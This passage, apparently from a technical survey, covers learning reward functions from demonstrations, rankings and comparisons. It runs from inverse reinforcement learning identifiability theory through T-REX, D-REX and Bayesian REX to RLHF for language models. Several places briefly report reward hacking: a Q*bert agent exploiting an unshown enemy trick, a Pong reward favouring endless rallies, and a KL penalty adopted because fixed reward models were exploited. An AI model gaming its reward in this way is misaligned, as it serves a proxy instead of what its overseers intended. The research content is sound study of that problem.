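Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 could see the total reward of each trajectory, and six also saw the TAC score. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five, and the six found the work less demanding. The difference in landing rates is statistically significant, but the lower group's mean of 20% and standard error of 20 percentage points suggest that one of the five people succeeded and four failed.

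Like any test on recorded behaviour, TAC can't detect a reward's errors in situations the recordings don't include. For example, if no trajectory passes the spot behind the wall, the Mirage reward gets a perfect score. In the landing study, the researchers reduced this risk by collecting clips from agents trained on many different rewards.

Muslimani and colleagues also turned TAC into a training loss for reward models, called Soft-TAC. For each pair it is

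1 − y tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise, G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns, and α sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. One wrong answer can never add more than 2 to this loss, whereas the plain Bradley–Terry loss has no such limit. They proved that, for very large α, the best reward model is the same with and without label noise, provided that each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. In three standard control tasks, reward models trained with Soft-TAC did at least as well as those trained with the usual loss, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 they produced more clearly different driving styles. The proof covers random mistakes, so it offers no protection against an annotator who consistently prefers hitting the ball to winning the point.

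## 2018–2026: what demonstrations and comparisons can and cannot reveal

An annotator who always picks hitting the ball over winning the point may value hitting the ball or may keep making the same mistake, and the recorded answers are the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never show which explanation is correct.

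### Rational or anti-rational?

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer who knows the person's whole policy π still has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward.

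Most of these pairs are absurd, so it seems natural to prefer the simplest one, meaning the pair with the shortest computer program that describes it. But this doesn't help. Let −p be the planner that does what p would do for the opposite reward, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

and the program for the second pair is the program for the first with two minus signs added.

In the two-state world from 2000, the expert leaves A and stays in B. A rational person with rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B would behave this way, and so would a person with rewards of 0 and −1 who always does whatever brings the lowest total. A helpful machine should take the first person to B and keep the second away from it. Watching the expert in other environments would not reveal which description is right, because the two people would behave the same way everywhere. Comparisons have the same problem,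 since an annotator with reward −R who always picks the worse clip gives the same answers as one with reward R who always picks the better clip.

Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always produces π. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever action the person takes with a planner that looks only one step ahead. Both need little more than a description of π, which every pair that fits π must contain. A realistic account of a person would also have to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the realistic pair more complex than the absurd ones, but they state this step as a conjecture. Their result also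 assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name.

Most researchers respond by assuming something about how people err. If people are Boltzmann-rational, they choose better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the anti-rational pair but not a person who enjoys each action they take, so the observer also needs an assumption about the reward. Other researchers have modelled specific errors, such as planning too few steps ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data but ran into significant practical difficulties, according to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

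Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because no observation can confirm them. People must share some of them, since they often agree about what another person wants and when that person has made a mistake.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can help too. Suppose Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Alice were a program, its code would show which estimate it used, as long as one could tell which variable represented Bob's chances. This is much harder to do with a human brain. One could ask Alice, but her answer would be more behaviour, which is informative only if one assumes that she answers honestly.

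### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which rewards an observer cannot tell apart even with an exactly right model of the person and unlimited data. Potential shaping is one source of ambiguity. They found another, which they called S′-redistribution, for rewards that depend on the next state. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

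For example, suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time and in a pit the other half. Rewards of 10 for the ledge and −10 for the pit average zero, and so do the same rewards swapped. The expert has to decide whether to jump before knowing the outcome, so both reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
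| Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Maximum causal entropy policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to the rewards of impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and changes to the rewards of moves the agent can never reach |
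| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least multiplication by a positive number and changes to impossible moves; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero |

The noisy comparisons in the table follow the Bradley–Terry model. They reveal more than error-free comparisons because the error rate indicates how much the two options differ in reward. But the result for clips requires the exact probability of every answer. It also requires unusual comparisons, such as a single step against an empty clip, whereas the Atari experiments compared only clips of equal length.

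Even error-free comparisons reveal only how runs rank, which may not be enough to choose well when actions have random results. Suppose each run of a task brings a single reward of 0, 1 or 3. A learned reward of 0, 1 or 1.5 for the same runs fits every comparison equally well. Given a choice between a certain 1 and a coin flip between 0 and 3, an agent should take the coin flip, which averages 1.5. Under the learned reward, the coin flip averages 0.75, so the agent takes the certain 1.

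Most of the other ambiguity is harmless if the agent acts in the environment where the observer collected the data. Every reward that fits a Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy expert ranks all policies in that environment correctly. A reward that fits an optimal expert has the right optimal policies, though it may rank the others wrongly. Recordings reveal less than the table indicates, because an optimal expert may never visit some states.

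### When the environment changes

In the jump example, rewards of x for the ledge and −x for the pit fit the expert's behaviour for any x. If better shoes raise the chance of reaching the ledge to 90%, the average reward of jumping becomes 0.9x − 0.1x = 0.8x, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward can fit all the expert's behaviour in the first and still give the action any average reward in the second.

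This theorem needs rewards that depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, but the observer may still learn a reward of the form

R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where P contains the old transition probabilities. In the old environment the added terms are harmless. In a new one they no longer cancel, which is the problem that Fu and colleagues tried to avoid with a state-only reward.

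One remedy is to watch the expert in several environments. Suppose the expert can also walk away for a reward of 0, and the observer knows how noisy the expert's choices are. The choices then show that jumping is worth 0 with the old shoes and 8 with the new ones. Only rewards of 10 for the ledge and −10 for the pit fit both values. Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining environments reduces ambiguity for maximum causal entropy experts.

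Another remedy is to combine different kinds of data. An annotator can compare a clip that ends on the ledge with one that ends in the pit and show which outcome is better, which no demonstration of the original jump can do. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, unless one already reveals everything the other does. They add that most kinds of data are ambiguous in similar ways within a single environment, so a new environment may help more than a new kind of feedback. Neither remedy can rule out the anti-rational person.

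### How wrong may the model of the person be?

The table assumes that people are optimal, Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in this assumption are harmless. They counted an error as harmless if the learned reward had the same optimal policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranked all policies the same way.

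A method that assumes an optimal expert tolerates no error by either standard. By the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model gives the right optimal policies for any demonstrator who, in every state, takes every action at least sometimes and the best ones most often. A habitual mistake breaks this condition if the wrong action is the most frequent one. By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong value of α, the observer's confidence in the expert, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy.

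Neither model is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the difference between rewards with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. They proved that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can put the learned reward at least 0.5 from the true one, a distance typical of two unrelated rewards. In 2022, they had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward.

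The two-state world shows how this happens. The true rewards are 0 in A and 1 in B, and the expert's discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91. Potential shaping with Φ(A) = 1,000 and Φ(B) = 0 gives the observer this reward:

| Action | Learned reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | −90 |
| Leave A | −1,000 |
| Stay in B | 1 |
| Leave B | 911 |

With a discount factor of 0.91, the best policy is to go to B and stay there, so the reward fits the expert's behaviour perfectly. With 0.9, the shaping no longer cancels and leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for every move into A. Staying in A forever then has a value of −900, while moving to B and staying there has a value of −991. An agent that optimises the learned reward with the expert's true discount factor therefore stays in A, the opposite of what the expert wants. If the observer's guess were closer to 0.9, a larger potential would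 have the same effect. An agent that planned with 0.91 would behave correctly here, but the theorem also covers that case, using other rewards.

Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Suppose two actions differ in Q-value by 0.001 and α is 1. The expert picks the better action 50.025% of the time, and would pick that action 49.975% of the time under the opposite reward. The observer would need about a million choices for this difference to equal one standard error, even though the two rewards rank the actions in opposite order. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward has this problem. Requiring all rewards to have the same overall size does not prevent it, because one can add the same large constant to both rewards.

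These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee, even if the method works for nearly all others. The learned reward in the table above is also strange, and Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards would steer the observer away from it. The theorems therefore do not show how often a realistic mistake leads to a bad reward. Experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), which Skalse and Abate cite, are more encouraging. Wrong models of the person could cause large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

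### Returning every reward that fits

Instead of choosing one reward, a program can return all those that make the expert optimal, known as the feasible reward set. Ng and Russell's inequalities already define this set. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study it for tasks that last H steps, without discounting. A reward function r_h for step h fits the expert exactly when it has the form

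r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_s′ p_h(s′|s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) − A_h(s, a)

where p_h contains the transition probabilities. The values V_h can be any numbers, except that they are zero after the last step. The penalty A_h is zero for actions that the expert takes and zero or more for the others. The terms with V are potential shaping of a zero reward, and the penalties make the expert's actions better than the rest.

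To compute the set, a program needs the transition probabilities, which it may have to estimate. Metelli and colleagues count an estimated set as accurate to within ε if every reward in it is within ε of some reward in the true set, and vice versa. With S states, A actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and transition probabilities that don't change over time, they proved that some problems require an average of at least

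(1/512) × (H²SA/ε²) × (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples to achieve this with probability 1 − δ. For each sample, the program picks a state and an action and observes the next state. The bound holds even if the program already knows the expert's policy, so all this effort goes into learning how the environment works.

In the hard cases used to prove the bound, one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a good state. The program has to find that action, because it determines which rewards make the expert's choice optimal. With 25 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the bound is about 53,000 samples. Sampling every state and action equally often is nearly optimal in theory, since the number of samples it needs grows at the same rate as the bound, apart from logarithmic factors. But its constants are much larger, and its guarantee requires about 10 billion samples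 for the same values.

Prior knowledge can narrow the set of rewards that explain a demonstration. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose goals change over time. If the reward can differ at every step, too many explanations fit, so they look for the one with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task, extends a constant reward backwards as far as it fits, and then starts a new one. They proved that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. They also give a method for finding rewards built from as few features as possible.

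However, a restriction that removes strange rewards can make the result more sensitive to errors in the environment model. Suppose the expert's action leads to state G with probability 50.1% and to state B otherwise, while the alternative leads to each state half the time. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert's choice implies that G is at least as good as B. An estimate of 49.9% instead of 50.1% reverses this conclusion. If rewards could also depend on the action, a tiny reward for the expert's action could make up for the error. Metelli and colleagues use a similar example to show that when the estimates change slightly, the feasible set can change abruptly if rewards are restricted to states, but changes only slightly if they are unrestricted.

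### Several imperfect demonstrators

Definitions of the feasible set usually assume that the expert is optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) instead set a limit on how far each demonstrator's performance may fall below the optimum. Their method discards any reward under which a demonstrator would fall short by more than their limit. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards, and the true reward stays in it if the limits are correct.

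They proved two guarantees. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. The second applies when the demonstrators together rule out every reward under which the best policy would score badly, even if none of them is close to optimal.

They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one portal. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short of the optimum under the learned reward, so lower is better:

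| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum entropy method hardly improved because it gives higher rewards to common behaviour, and most demonstrators walked past most portals. The feasible set could combine what each demonstrator knew, but it still contains useless rewards, such as one that is constant everywhere. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor.

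Limits that are too strict can exclude the true reward, but almost any reward fits if they are too loose. When the right limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. The limits are a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because they set in advance how badly each person may be failing to get what they want.

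## 2019–2026: ranked demonstrations, several kinds of feedback, and language models

Kim and colleagues' method requires someone to state how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum. Judging which of two demonstrations is better is usually easier. T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), a method from 2019, needs only a ranking of the demonstrations, and its agents often play much better than the best of them.

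### Learning from bad players

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume the demonstrator is nearly optimal and look for a reward that makes this true, but the assumption is poor when the demonstrator plays badly. T-REX instead looks for a reward that explains how the demonstrations are ranked. Suppose three Breakout players hit 5, 10 and 20 bricks. A reward that rises with the number of bricks hit ranks the players correctly, and it will probably also rank 40 bricks above 20, even though no player hit 40.

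*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* describes the procedure for Atari:

1. Rank 12 recorded games from worst to best, which gives 66 pairs.
2. Cut 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 screens long, from these games, and label the snippet from the better game as preferred.
3. Train a reward network on these labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.
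4. Freeze the network and train a new agent on its rewards for 50 million frames.

In step 2, the snippet from the better game never starts earlier than the snippet from the worse one. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one, and it encourages rewards that grow as the player makes progress. Some labels are still wrong because good games contain weak moments. The network takes only the screens as input, so the recordings don't have to include the joystick moves.

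The demonstrations came from agents at early stages of training on the true score. In one set of runs the ranking followed the score. In another, online workers watched pairs of games and the majority of six answers decided. Each score below is the best of three training runs:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Human labels that were correct | T-REX, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
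| BeamRider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

The agents beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games with the true ranking, and in five with human labels. The human labels were surprisingly inaccurate, but this did no harm in BeamRider, perhaps because most of the mistakes there were between demonstrations of similar quality.

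The Q\*bert scores are a poor measure of the learned reward, which hardly matched the game's score. The agent had found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the reward network learned to give higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won, much like the endless rallies of 2017.

T-REX also did not solve the exploration problem that Ibarz and colleagues had used demonstrations to address. Trained on recordings of human novices, it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600. Ranked demonstrations help T-REX learn a reward function, but the agent trained on that function still starts from random play and has to find the rewards by itself.

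### Making the ranking out of noise

Often there are demonstrations but nobody to rank them. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produced the ranking by deliberately making a player worse. Their method, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), first trains a policy by behavioural cloning. The cloned policy then plays at different noise levels, where noise level ε means that it takes a random action with probability ε. D-REX ranks games with less noise higher, on the assumption that they are better, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

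The Atari experiments used ten demonstrations and five noise levels from 0.02 to 1, with 20 games at each level. This gives 4,000 pairs of games with different noise levels, without any human labels. If the clone shoots fewer enemies as noise increases, the learned reward for shooting rises. Something equally common at every noise level gets little weight.

They also proved a condition under which an agent trained on a learned reward must beat the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Then it is enough that

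demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

where e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and d is the largest difference between the agent's feature expectations and those of the optimal policy. With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and d = 0, the right-hand side is 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best conceivable return is 100, so the agent is certain to beat any demonstrator who falls more than 2 points short of the optimum. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is bad. It does not say how to make e small, and nobody can measure e without the true reward.

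The agents beat the best demonstration in six of seven Atari games, scoring, for example, 7,220 points against 2,216 in BeamRider and 248 against 134 in Enduro. In Pong they scored −9.5, while the clone scored 8.6. These scores are again from the best of three runs. As a check, Brown and colleagues trained agents with a reward of 1 for every step they survived. D-REX did better in every game except Pong, so it had usually learned more than a bonus for staying alive.

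D-REX depends on noise making the player worse. Brown and colleagues confirmed this on average for the seven games and two simulated robots. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that it may not hold in more complex tasks. A clone stuck against a wall, for instance, may do better with a little noise. The same paper points out that both T-REX and D-REX train the agent on a fixed reward, which can be wrong in states missing from the recordings.

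### Many rewards from one ranking

A distribution over rewards can help to detect such errors. PolicyWalk, the 2007 sampler, is too slow for Atari because it needs the optimal Q-values for every candidate reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided the Q-values by using rankings as the data. Their method, Bayesian REX, only has to add up each candidate's rewards over each recording and compute the Bradley–Terry probability of the ranking.

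Running every recording through a neural network for every candidate would still be slow. They therefore trained the network once, froze all of it except the last layer, and sampled only that layer's weights w. The frozen part turns each state s into 64 numbers φ(s), and the reward is w · φ(s). For a recording τ, the total reward is

Σ_s w · φ(s) = w · Φ_τ

where Φ_τ is the sum of φ(s) over the recording, which the program computes once. With 12 recordings, a new candidate then costs 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

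A reward that depends only on these 64 numbers can't use information that the frozen layers didn't capture. To make the numbers more informative, the network was also trained on the recordings to reconstruct each screen and to predict the next screen, the action between two screens and the time between them. Combining these tasks with the ranking loss worked better than using either alone.

Brown and colleagues used the same 12 demonstrations as T-REX for five games. Agents trained on the mean reward scored higher than T-REX in BeamRider (5,505), Breakout (391) and Space Invaders (1,119), and lower in Enduro (488) and Seaquest (735). Agents trained on the most probable reward did slightly better than those trained on the mean in BeamRider and Breakout but scored only 135 in Enduro. As in Choi and Kim's experiments, neither the mean nor the most probable reward was always better.

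The samples are most useful for judging a policy before anyone relies on it. A policy's value under a sampled reward is w times its feature expectations, so one set of test games gives its value under all the samples. Brown and colleagues reported the mean of these values and the 5th percentile, which the policy's value exceeds under 95% of the sampled rewards. One of the policies they evaluated never presses a button. In BeamRider it survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps, and in Breakout it never releases the ball.

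| Game and policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| BeamRider, no buttons | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, no buttons | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |

In BeamRider, the mean is misleading but the 5th percentile is not. In Breakout, the 5th percentile is far lower for the excellent player than for the one that does nothing. This is because the best demonstration hit so few bricks that the posterior still gave some probability to a penalty for hitting the upper layers. A low 5th percentile therefore shows that a policy is unfamiliar, not necessarily that it is bad. Adding one game from each of these two policies to the ranking raised the 5th percentile to 289 for the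 excellent player and lowered it to −13.5 for the idle one.

### One formula for every signal

By 2020 researchers had learned rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, approval and several other signals, mostly with a separate model for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating all of them as a noisy choice from a set of options. If a person chooses option c from a set C, then

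P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the best. The function ψ, called the grounding, translates each option into robot behaviour, because the reward r applies only to behaviour. (If an option could lead to several behaviours, the formula uses their average reward.)

For a comparison, C contains the two clips, and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the person could have demonstrated, and the formula is Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model for a world without random transitions.

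Suppose a robot can take three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. An annotator who sees the first two picks the first with probability 0.731. A demonstrator who can choose among all three takes the first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1) = 0.665. If the third route's reward were 5 instead, the annotator would be just as likely to pick the first route, so that choice provides no evidence about the third route's reward. But the demonstrator would take the first route with probability only 0.047, so a demonstration of that route is strong evidence against a reward of 5.

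For other signals, the options the person chose between are less obvious. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. The grounding of "off" is the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and that of "leave it running" is the path it had planned. If the planned path has a reward of −5 because it would knock over a vase, and standing still has a reward of 0, the person presses the button with probability 0.993. A row of shoes by the door is also evidence about the reward, because somebody chose to put them there.

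Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may assume the wrong set of options when the person isn't choosing from an explicit list. If a joystick only allows slow movement, for example, every demonstration will be slow. A robot that assumes the person could have moved it quickly will infer that they prefer slow movement.

### Joining demonstrations and comparisons

With a probability for each signal, Bayes' theorem tells us how to combine them, by multiplying the probabilities together. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, did this for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The demonstrations come first and provide a prior over the weights:

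b(w) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · Σ_i Φ(ξ_i))

where Φ(ξ_i) contains the feature totals of demonstration i. The robot then shows the person sets of trajectories and updates b after each answer.

The order in which a robot collects demonstrations and answers matters, even though the same data give the same posterior in any order, because the robot chooses its questions and can ask about whatever the demonstrations left open. Bıyık and colleagues proved that starting with demonstrations yields the most information. Their robot also considers how hard a question is to answer. It would not ask whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, even if the answer would halve the remaining possibilities, because nobody can tell the difference. It stops asking when the expected benefit of an answer is too small to justify the time it takes.

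The formula for b leaves out the sum over other trajectories, as Ramachandran and Amir's posterior did in 2007. As a result, a feature with a high total in every possible trajectory gets a high weight, even though the demonstrator could not have avoided a high total. Still, in tests with users and a Fetch robot arm, the combined method learned rewards more efficiently than methods that used only one source.

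The Atari system of 2018 instead turned demonstrations into comparisons by labelling them as better than the agent's early clips. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, extended this idea to a method called LEOPARD. (This is Jason Brown, not the Daniel Brown of the REX papers.) They rank all good demonstrations above all of the agent's trajectories, and all deliberately bad demonstrations below them. For each trajectory i in such a ranking, the model asks how likely a person would be to choose it over everything ranked lower:

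P(i) = exp(βR_i) / (exp(βR_i) + Σ_k exp(βR_k))

where the sum runs over the trajectories k ranked below i. This is Jeon and colleagues' formula with a short list of recorded trajectories in place of every possible one, so it is easy to compute. An ordinary comparison is a ranking of two clips.

Unlike the 2018 system, LEOPARD keeps ranking demonstrations above the agent's behaviour throughout training. If the agent became better than the demonstrator, these rankings would be wrong, as they would have been in Enduro.

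A third approach gives each kind of feedback its own probability model and fits one reward to all the feedback at once. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) did this by extending AVRIL, the fast variational method of 2021. It kept AVRIL's two networks, one for rewards and one for Q-values, but changed the training objective to add up the log-probabilities of all the feedback. The method learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops. It uses the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons.

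For ratings, the model has thresholds ψ_1, ψ_2 and so on along the scale of total reward. A trajectory with total reward R gets rating k with probability

F(ψ_k − R) − F(ψ_{k−1} − R), where F(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

With three ratings, thresholds at 0 and 2, and R = 1, the probabilities are 27% for "poor", 46% for "fair" and 27% for "good". The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the step from "poor" to "fair" can be larger than the one from "fair" to "good".

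For stops, the model assumes that a supervisor loses patience as mistakes accumulate. The size of each mistake is the difference in Q-value between the best action and the one taken. If D is the total so far, with older mistakes weighted less, the supervisor stops the agent at the next step with probability 1 − exp(−λD). With λ = 0.1 and D = 5, the probability is 39%.

As Baur and colleagues point out, the formula doesn't require anyone to decide how much one demonstration should count relative to 25 comparisons. But someone still makes that decision indirectly by choosing or estimating β for demonstrations, since a higher β makes each one count for more.

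### Do more kinds of feedback help?

Three recent studies tested this, all with simulated feedback. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They generated six kinds of feedback for ten tasks, mostly simulated robots and highway driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (the average reward of a group of similar states and actions) and comparisons between such groups. They trained a separate reward model on about 10,000 examples of each kind, then trained agents on each reward model.

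Other kinds of feedback did at least as well as comparisons. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, but the descriptions came directly from averages of the true reward, and a person could hardly supply 10,000 of them. Averaging all six reward models did as well as the best single kind of feedback on the half-cheetah, but no better than the average single kind on a two-legged walker.

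Metz and colleagues also found that a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well an agent would learn. On the humanoid task, some learned rewards correlated weakly with the true one, yet the agents trained on them performed almost as well as the expert. On the ant task, the correlation was high but the agents performed badly.

The LEOPARD study used four tasks and 16 runs of each method. With comparisons and good demonstrations, LEOPARD scored 5,650 on the half-cheetah, while the best rival, which learned a reward from demonstrations first and then adjusted it with comparisons, scored 1,540. It also won clearly on the other three tasks. The study then varied the feedback while keeping the total amount roughly constant:

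| Feedback | Half-cheetah | Cliff walking | Lunar lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture is best everywhere. Comparisons with good demonstrations are a reasonable default, though their lead over good demonstrations alone on the half-cheetah is within the margin of error. Bad demonstrations helped only in cliff walking, where one wrong step is very costly. On the half-cheetah and the ant, they took the place of more useful feedback. (The cliff-walking averages leave out a few runs with extremely low scores.)

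MAVRL had the clearest gains. Its scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59 | 80 | 41 | 84 | 100 |
| Grid with rare rewards | 80 | 95 | 59 | 90 | 100 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 47 | 60 | 46 | 95 |
| Acrobot (swinging robot) | 74 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
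| CartPole (pole balancing) | 92 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Lunar lander | 48 | 116 | 57 | 69 | 94 |

The combinations in the last column also had more data, because each kind of feedback came in a fixed amount. When Baur and colleagues kept the total constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the last three tasks, but on the grids one informative kind was often better than a mixture. Part of the advantage in the table therefore comes from the extra data.

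Fitting one reward jointly worked much better than training separate reward models and averaging them. The averaged models scored 55 on the cliff grid and 60 on the lunar lander. Joint fitting also gave some protection against bad data. Agents on the cliff and rare-reward grids kept at least 90% of their performance when Baur and colleagues made comparisons, ratings or stops less reliable than the model assumed. With unreliable demonstrations, they kept only 38% and 50%.

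Even the rewards that led to near-perfect grid scores were far from the true ones, with average EPIC distances between 0.38 and 0.52 (correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.5). Such rewards might fail outside these grids. None of the three studies included Atari games or human annotators, so they do not show whether the mixtures would have improved on the 2018 results.

### From games to language models

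Training language models became the main use of rewards learned from comparisons. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of a word), and annotators compare whole answers instead of clips. Inverse reinforcement learning usually requires known or estimated transition probabilities. For language models, they are known exactly, because adding a given token to a text always gives the same new text.

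Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied learning from human comparisons to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make a model's text more positive or more descriptive in style. With 60,000 comparisons of summaries, the model mostly learned to copy sentences from the article. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues, also at OpenAI, first trained a model to imitate summaries written by people and then improved it with comparisons. Annotators preferred its summaries to the human ones.

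OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used the same sequence of steps to train a model to follow general instructions. The model first learned to imitate answers written by annotators. Annotators then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned from the resulting pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs, just as 12 games gave T-REX 66. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on the predicted reward. Annotators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

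These projects collected comparisons in batches and trained on a reward model that stayed fixed for long periods, which had led to reward hacking in Atari. They therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − κ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

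π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula again, except that each answer also counts in proportion to its original probability. Suppose the starting model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With κ = 1, the second answer's probability rises to 0.40. With κ = 0.1, it rises to 0.9998.

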